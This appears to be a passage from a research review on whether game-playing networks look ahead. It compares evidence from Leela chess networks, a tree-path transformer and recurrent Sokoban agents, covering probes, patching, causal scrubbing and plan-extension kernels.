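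p.b. collected 193,704 problems from a German society for chess composition. People invent such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. After removing problems with altered rules, checking the solutions with Stockfish and keeping only those with a single winning move, p.b. had 1,895, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves by White.

The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but the other results were not what p.b. expected from a player that calculates:

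- It solved deeper mates *more* often than shallower ones.
- Its average win probability on the mates it solved was about 40%, whatever their depth. On those it failed, the average was about 30%.
- Even among solved problems, the forecast fell to zero when White was far behind in material.

The result on depth is the weakest of these. p.b. suggests that shorter problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to do something clever in. If so, the first moves of deeper problems would be easier to guess, and a simulator might also do better on them.

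The forecasts are harder to explain away, because a network that had followed a line to checkmate and trusted the result should be far more confident than the average of 40%. That average could include a group of problems with forecasts near 100%, but p.b. also compared the full distributions and found little difference between solved and unsolved problems. So in most of these problems, the network probably chose the right move for some reason other than having seen the mate.

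In a reply, Jenner's team largely accepted this but attributed it to the choice of problems. The network may often find these first moves partly by luck, because they look natural even to a player who does not know why they work. The look-ahead study had used a weaker network to filter out such cases. The team predicted that on p.b.'s problems the weak network would give the right first move a fair probability, Leela would often get later moves wrong, and patching would have smaller effects.

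p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected critics to object that this would select exactly the problems that such networks are bad at. The two sides were not far apart in the end. p.b. accepted that the results could come from a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps, and the reply found it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead. T82's average forecast of 63.0% on the filtered Lichess puzzles that it solves, reported by Sandmann and colleagues, also suggests that the two sets differ, although that is still well short of certainty.

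p.b. proposed one more test, which was to train the network further on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Patterns learned from normal games would be of little use, but a general procedure for following moves should carry over. The reply expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly because some patterns would transfer. Quick learning would therefore not settle the matter.

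### Boards with impossible or unusual pieces

To test a network on unfamiliar positions, researchers need to know which positions it was trained on. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own 270-million-parameter network on Ruoss and colleagues' data. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. The network outputs a move in a single pass and is not restricted to legal moves.

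| Positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's first choice | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Invented boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

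The network lost little accuracy on puzzles and a great deal on ordinary game positions. A simulator could show this difference because a puzzle usually has one forced line with a clear result, while an ordinary position requires a judgement of who stands better, which could suffer on a strange board. But a recogniser would show the same difference if the winning pattern did not involve the extra piece. For example, a knight sacrifice on g6 still works if White has a third queen idle on a1. The unfamiliar puzzles were also slightly shorter, averaging 3.4 moves against 3.7 for the familiar ones.

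On the invented boards, agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure of how well the network plays, because a player with 15 knights has many ways to win. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 13.8% of the time. If White had 80 legal moves, a random move would be in the top ten 12.5% of the time.

The four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles all involved a *pinned* piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king. In one, the network attempted mate with a queen that was shielding its king from the opponent's queen. Pins are a small test of whether the network accounts for a move's consequences, because the move's legality depends on the position after it. The network made this mistake in only 4 of 342 positions that contained a pin, but pins are common in training games, so it could have learned to recognise them.

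### Chess960 and Horde

In Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order and the rules are otherwise almost unchanged. Memorised openings are useless, and unusual arrangements can persist well into the game. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Chess960, its rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539.

Mészáros and colleagues had their network play Stockfish at five weakened levels. It scored 61% in standard chess, finishing between levels 2 and 3, but 36% in Chess960, finishing between levels 0 and 1. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so poor opening moves by the network cannot explain the lower score.

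On Lichess, the network's rating was nearly the same in standard bullet games (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled pieces handicap them too, while Stockfish searches as usual. But the two ratings come from games against different opponents, who were human in 57% of the Chess960 games and only 14% of the bullet games.

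The network's first moves in Chess960 look like habit. Across 959 shuffled starting positions, it moved the pawn in front of c1 or d1 two squares forward 695 times, while Stockfish did so 267 times. A recogniser would play this way, but a simulator would also have to rely on general preferences here, because a starting position has no short forced line to calculate.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the play of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network collapses on Chess960, but Ruoss and colleagues report a Chess960 rating only for their smallest network. In their own experiment, Lomasov and colleagues found that probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on Chess960. For example, accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. This is little evidence about look-ahead, because the probes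 themselves may have failed to transfer and the concepts describe the present position.

*Horde* is a more extreme variant. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Mészáros and colleagues' network finished last against five versions of an engine adapted to the variant, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. It did better as Black, even though Black's goal differs from normal chess, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually good in normal chess too.

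| Test | A recogniser should | A simulator should | Which prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed mates | Give moderate forecasts even when it picks the right move | Solve fewer deep mates and forecast a win when it sees one | The recogniser's |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar pieces | Do worse, unless the pattern survives the extra pieces | Do about as well as before | The simulator's, but surviving patterns would also explain it |
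| Game positions with unfamiliar pieces | Do worse | Do worse if its evaluation suffers | Both |
| Chess960 | Do worse | Do worse in quiet positions but not in forced lines | Both, since the results do not separate the two kinds of position |
| Horde | Do badly | Do badly, because it evaluates positions by the wrong goal | Both |

### Separating length from familiarity

A simulator must follow moves, suggest plausible ones at each step and judge the position at the end. If it learned to suggest and judge from ordinary games, it may do either badly on a strange board, and so follow the wrong line or misjudge the right one. A recogniser may still succeed on such a board, because many tactics look the same wherever the pieces started. Neither failure in Horde nor success with a third queen can therefore show whether a network is a simulator or a recogniser.

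A better test would vary the length of the line and its familiarity separately. Researchers could pick two common tactics, such as luring a pawn off the h-column and luring a defender away from the mating square, and remove from the training data every position whose best line combines them. Mészáros and colleagues have done similar filtering, though identifying tactics would be harder than counting queens. Researchers would then test the network on four groups of puzzles, pairing each line length (three or five moves) with each kind of combination (common in training or absent from it).

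The groups would have to match in other respects. Every line should end in checkmate, so that poor evaluation of strange positions cannot affect the result. The first moves should be equally surprising, as measured by the probability a weak network gives them, and the opponent should have equally few reasonable replies. The network should also find each later move when given the position where that move is played. This excludes puzzles that a simulator would fail only because it did not generate the right continuation.

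Solving 90% of the familiar puzzles and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, at both three and five moves, would suggest that the network is a recogniser. Solving 90% of the three-move puzzles and 70% of the five-move ones, regardless of familiarity, would suggest a simulator running out of layers. Researchers should score only the first move, because longer lines give the network more chances to err even if no single choice is harder. A network that finds each of its moves 90% of the time will complete 81% of three-move lines, in which it moves twice, and 73% of five-move lines, in which it moves three times. Researchers should also record the first move's log odds, since a preference for safe play can override a solution that the network has found.

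The test also needs a second version of each puzzle in which one distant piece refutes the line, like the bishop that can block the rook's mate in the g6 puzzle. A network that sacrifices whenever the opposing king is exposed would solve every original puzzle, but it would also sacrifice in the second versions, where the sacrifice doesn't work.

The full engine could serve as a further control, because its external search certainly looks ahead. If the engine, on a small search budget, lost as much accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles as the network alone, the network's loss would not be evidence against a simulator.

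The discussion of the heuristics post mentions a test of language models that uses similar logic. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is the most common in ordinary text, while a shift of one takes the fewest steps. The models did well on both, which suggests that both familiarity and the number of steps matter. The post's author objected that a model could have learned a simple rule for shifting a letter by one place and be able to apply it only a few times in a row.

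A chess network could likewise chain a few simple rules, each handling the effect of one move. Like a simulator, it would pass the test on short, unfamiliar lines and fail on long ones. If each rule worked from the position the previous rule produced, the network would be computing the line, but confirming this would require testing whether each step inside the network depends on the one before it.

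## Planning networks in simpler tasks

Researchers can more easily test whether one step inside a network depends on another when they know exactly which steps the solution requires. They know this for two tasks simpler than chess, finding a path through a tree and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each task, they have worked out much of the procedure that trained networks use.

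### Climbing a tree one edge per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a small transformer trained to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes and branches out from one of them, the root, with at most two branches below each node. The network receives the edges between nodes in shuffled order, along with the root and a goal node that has nothing below it. It must output the path from root to goal, one node per forward pass.

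In a tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 5→8 and 5→9, the path from the root, 1, to the goal, 8, is 1, 2, 5, 8, so the network should first output 2. Nothing about node 1 shows whether to go down to 2 or to 3. Going up from 8 requires no choice, because at most one edge leads into each node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a theoretical paper from 2025, makes the same point that finding the path down in this task requires finding the path up first.

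The network has six layers with one attention head each, and it handles this tree as follows.

1. Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge, so the position that holds the 8 of 5→8 now also records the 5. It also copies the goal, 8, to the last position in the input, where the network makes its prediction.
2. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 8 and copies its other end, 5, to the last position.
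3. The head in layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies 2.
4. The head in layer 4 finds the edge that ends in 2 and copies 1, which is where the path starts. The network outputs 2, the node it passed just before.

Six layers are enough to climb five edges. For longer paths, the network climbs from other nodes at the same time, stores these partial paths at otherwise unused token positions, such as commas, and joins them in its later layers. As a fallback, the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. The network got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

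To test whether the network climbs the tree from the goal, Brinkmann and colleagues used *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with ones from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If the head in layer 3 supplies only the node two edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should work just as well. Such swaps preserved close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads must do something else there. Patching the stored partial paths had no effect on paths of up to four edges and a large effect on paths of more than five.

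Causal scrubbing identifies what information each head in the tree network supplies, whereas the ablations of L12H12 in T82 show only that a connection matters. But the activations swapped in during scrubbing always kept the node the same, so the results do not directly show that later heads would follow a different node if researchers inserted one. The analysis also covers only inputs that list the tree's edges from the bottom up.

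The tree network computes short paths step by step and relies partly on a rule of thumb for long ones. T82 could also mix the two methods.

### Sokoban and a definition of planning

In Sokoban, the player moves a worker around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. The worker cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

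The networks use a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They learn by trial and error from rewards, without a program that predicts what each move will do. They have three layers, each with 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square. The layers run three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*. Unlike T82, the networks are *recurrent*, meaning they reuse the same layers and carry activations over from one move to the next, so they can continue working on a plan as they play.

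*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. It says a network plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Jenner's working definition of look-ahead does not require evaluation, so a network could look ahead in chess without planning in this sense.

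### Reading the plan from each square

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the worker will later step onto a given square and, if so, from which direction. They trained others to predict whether the worker will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each probe's output is up, down, left, right or never. Its only input is the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, so it has just 160 parameters.

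The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Widening them to a 3-by-3 patch of squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan on the square it concerns. The raw-board probes are fairly easy to beat, because a linear probe that takes at most nine squares as input cannot trace a route across the board. The comparison therefore shows that the network has done some computation, but not how much.

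In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on another DRC network and tested them on hard levels. The probe for pushes had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and the probe for the worker's steps scored 72.3. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The push probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

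### Plans that improve with more time

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. Some changes looked like evaluation. In one level, the network first had a short route for a box through a corridor. Pushing the box into the corridor would have shut the worker out of the rest of the level, and within a few ticks a longer route replaced the short one. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route changed to a different target.

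These are chosen examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured how plans develop across 1,000 levels. They made the worker stand still for the first five steps of each level, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans matched the network's later play better as the ticks went on.

They also built levels in which an obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the network needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps respectively to solve at least half the levels. This pattern fits a search that takes longer to cover a longer route, but it also fits a recogniser, which would need more time to connect the two ends of a long corridor because information in this network mostly spreads one square per layer. The decoded plans help distinguish the two. In the examples shown, the worker's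 planned route grew back from the far end of the corridor, and the planned first push changed once the route reached the entrance.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes gains this extra time by walking the worker in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces the reward. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere (0.96 versus 0.60 F1 points per step). Forcing the worker to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles and raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%.

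### Making the network follow a different plan

Bush and colleagues used the probes to replace one plan with another. Each probe has a direction in the activations for each of its five answers, and adding that direction to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing that answer there. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long route. They added "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow to one square at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route.

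| Route changed | Directions used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Worker's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each success rate is an average over five probes, tested on 200 levels made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Random directions sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route. Their success varied widely from one direction to another, but the trained directions did much better in every layer. Disturbance alone is also unlikely to explain success rates above 90%, since the network had to complete the level.

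In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed along the rest of the long route, on squares where they had added nothing. The network had filled in the later steps to fit the one they inserted. The dependence criterion requires this kind of result, though the evidence here is only a few pictures.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried the harder task of changing single moves in difficult standard levels. Changing the represented direction of a push changed the actual push in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a push as changed if any of the three other directions worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. For the worker's steps, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and switched to it. The high success rates in the designed levels therefore overstate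 how easily researchers can redirect the network in general.

### How a route grows

Probes find directions that predict the plan, but they don't show how the network builds it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the parameters of the same DRC network as the 2024 study. They found that the network stores its plan in individual channels, which they call *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will be pushed right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store two different pushes for a square that boxes cross twice.

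The network extends these routes with *kernels*, small tables of weights that determine how the number on one square affects its neighbours. It applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. Suppose four squares in a row are labelled a, b, c and d, with a box on a and a target on d. The worker has to push the box right from a, b and c.

1. Kernels that read the board activate the box-right channel on a, next to the worker's starting push, and on c, next to the target.
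2. A forward kernel passes the activation from a to b, because a box pushed right from a will land on b. A backward kernel passes it from c to b, because a box moving right must come from b to reach c.
3. Where a route has to bend, weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, such as from box-right to box-down.
4. Negative contributions at the target and at walls stop the route from spreading too far.
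5. Other channels pick out the next action at the worker's square.

The kernels in the second step encode where a box ends up after a push. The network uses this rule to derive one step of the route from another, which distinguishes a simulator from a recogniser. The route itself records where the box will be, and the network does not build a full copy of the board after each push.

### How bad routes disappear

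The same kernels can remove a route. When a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the kernels pass the negative value back along the route until an alternative replaces it. In one level, a route growing backwards from a target went up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative value weakened the route back to an earlier junction, where the network then extended it in another direction and found the solution.

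Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative value at the wall positive. The network no longer backtracked, and the plan went through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Changing the sign prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower partly because negative values in those channels also have other causes, such as competition between routes.

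Channels for different directions compete by suppressing one another on the same square, and the strongest wins. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

It is less clear whether this amounts to search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because the team could not find a stored value for each plan. The 2025 study likened the strength of a route to a value and called the network an optimiser in Hubinger's sense.

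One of its experiments shows that this value is crude. The researchers gave the network two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. It does compare candidate plans, but the measure it uses only roughly tracks which plan is better.

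### How much of the behaviour this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar channels and kernels in four more networks they trained separately.

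The account also explains why the network failed on larger boards. It was trained on 10-by-10 grids (including the outer walls), and the 2024 study adapted it to larger ones. There it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but no larger, however long it was given to compute. The later study found that activation fades as a route gets longer. Making the kernels that update the network's memory 20% stronger let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. This repair follows from the idea that the network builds routes square by square, although a recogniser could also fail on large boards.

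The explanation is still partial. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the worker by one square, sometimes change which plan the network chooses.

### Comparing the evidence with chess

The table sets the main Sokoban results beside those for Leela's networks, using the six criteria for look-ahead.

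| Criterion | Chess | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Up to 92% accuracy for the 3rd move's target, but little success with the 7th | At least 90% of pushes predicted 50 steps ahead |
| Disturbance | Patching the 3rd move's target lowers the correct move's log odds by 1.88 | Erasing the memory in the path channels cuts the solve rate by 57.6% |
| Replacement | No result for future moves | Up to 98.8% success for the worker's route and 80.6% for a box's |
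| Dependence | No direct test | Changing the sign at an obstacle usually stops the network from dropping a long-term route |
| Unfamiliar positions | Mixed results, mostly from networks other than Leela's | Plans form with extra boxes and on larger boards, though many large levels remain unsolved |
| Comparison | Suggestive effects in puzzles with two good lines | Routes compete, but on a crude measure |

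The chess studies have no equivalent of the replacement results, the backtracking test or the kernels that extend a route. Their explanations are also narrower than the Sokoban one, because the Sokoban kernels are fixed parameters that operate in every level. Jenner and colleagues claim that future moves matter to Leela's output "in certain board states", and each pathway that Lin and colleagues traced in BT4 explains one position.

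Some of this difference comes from the networks rather than the amount of research. A recurrent network applies the same kernels repeatedly, so once it learns one step, it can take many. T82 runs each of its 15 layers once, with separate parameters for each, so it would have to learn the step separately in several layers. The tree network did this, which shows that a transformer can. Researchers also cannot give T82 extra ticks and watch a line of moves get longer. But planning in Sokoban may not require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network.

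A more serious limit is that Sokoban has no opponent. A Sokoban route works if every step is possible, so a network can build it from both ends and join the pieces. A chess line also has to work against the opponent's best replies. Building from both ends might suit the helpmates that p.b. proposed as a test, because both players cooperate in them, but in ordinary chess it would find mates that the opponent can easily prevent.

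Go has long forced lines with two players. In a *ladder*, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, usually in a zigzag across the board. The group escapes if it reaches a friendly stone in its path, and is captured if it reaches the edge. Following a ladder to the end can take about 60 moves, according to xela's *How LZ reads out ladders*. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) found that a very small set of components in the Go network Leela Zero is causally responsible for its evaluation of ladders. This is evidence of a specialised mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism follows the moves. The zigzag is so regular that a network could act as a recogniser, checking for a stone along the path without playing out the ladder.

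The playable area in these Sokoban levels has 64 squares, the same as a chessboard, but the moves are much simpler. The worker has four possible actions, and a push moves one box to a neighbouring square. A chess player usually has many more options, and a single move can open or close lines across the whole board, as the pawn's capture on g6 does in the knight-sacrifice puzzle. A kernel that connects only neighbouring squares could not carry such an effect across the board in one step, so a chess network that computes sequences of moves would need a different mechanism for updating the position.
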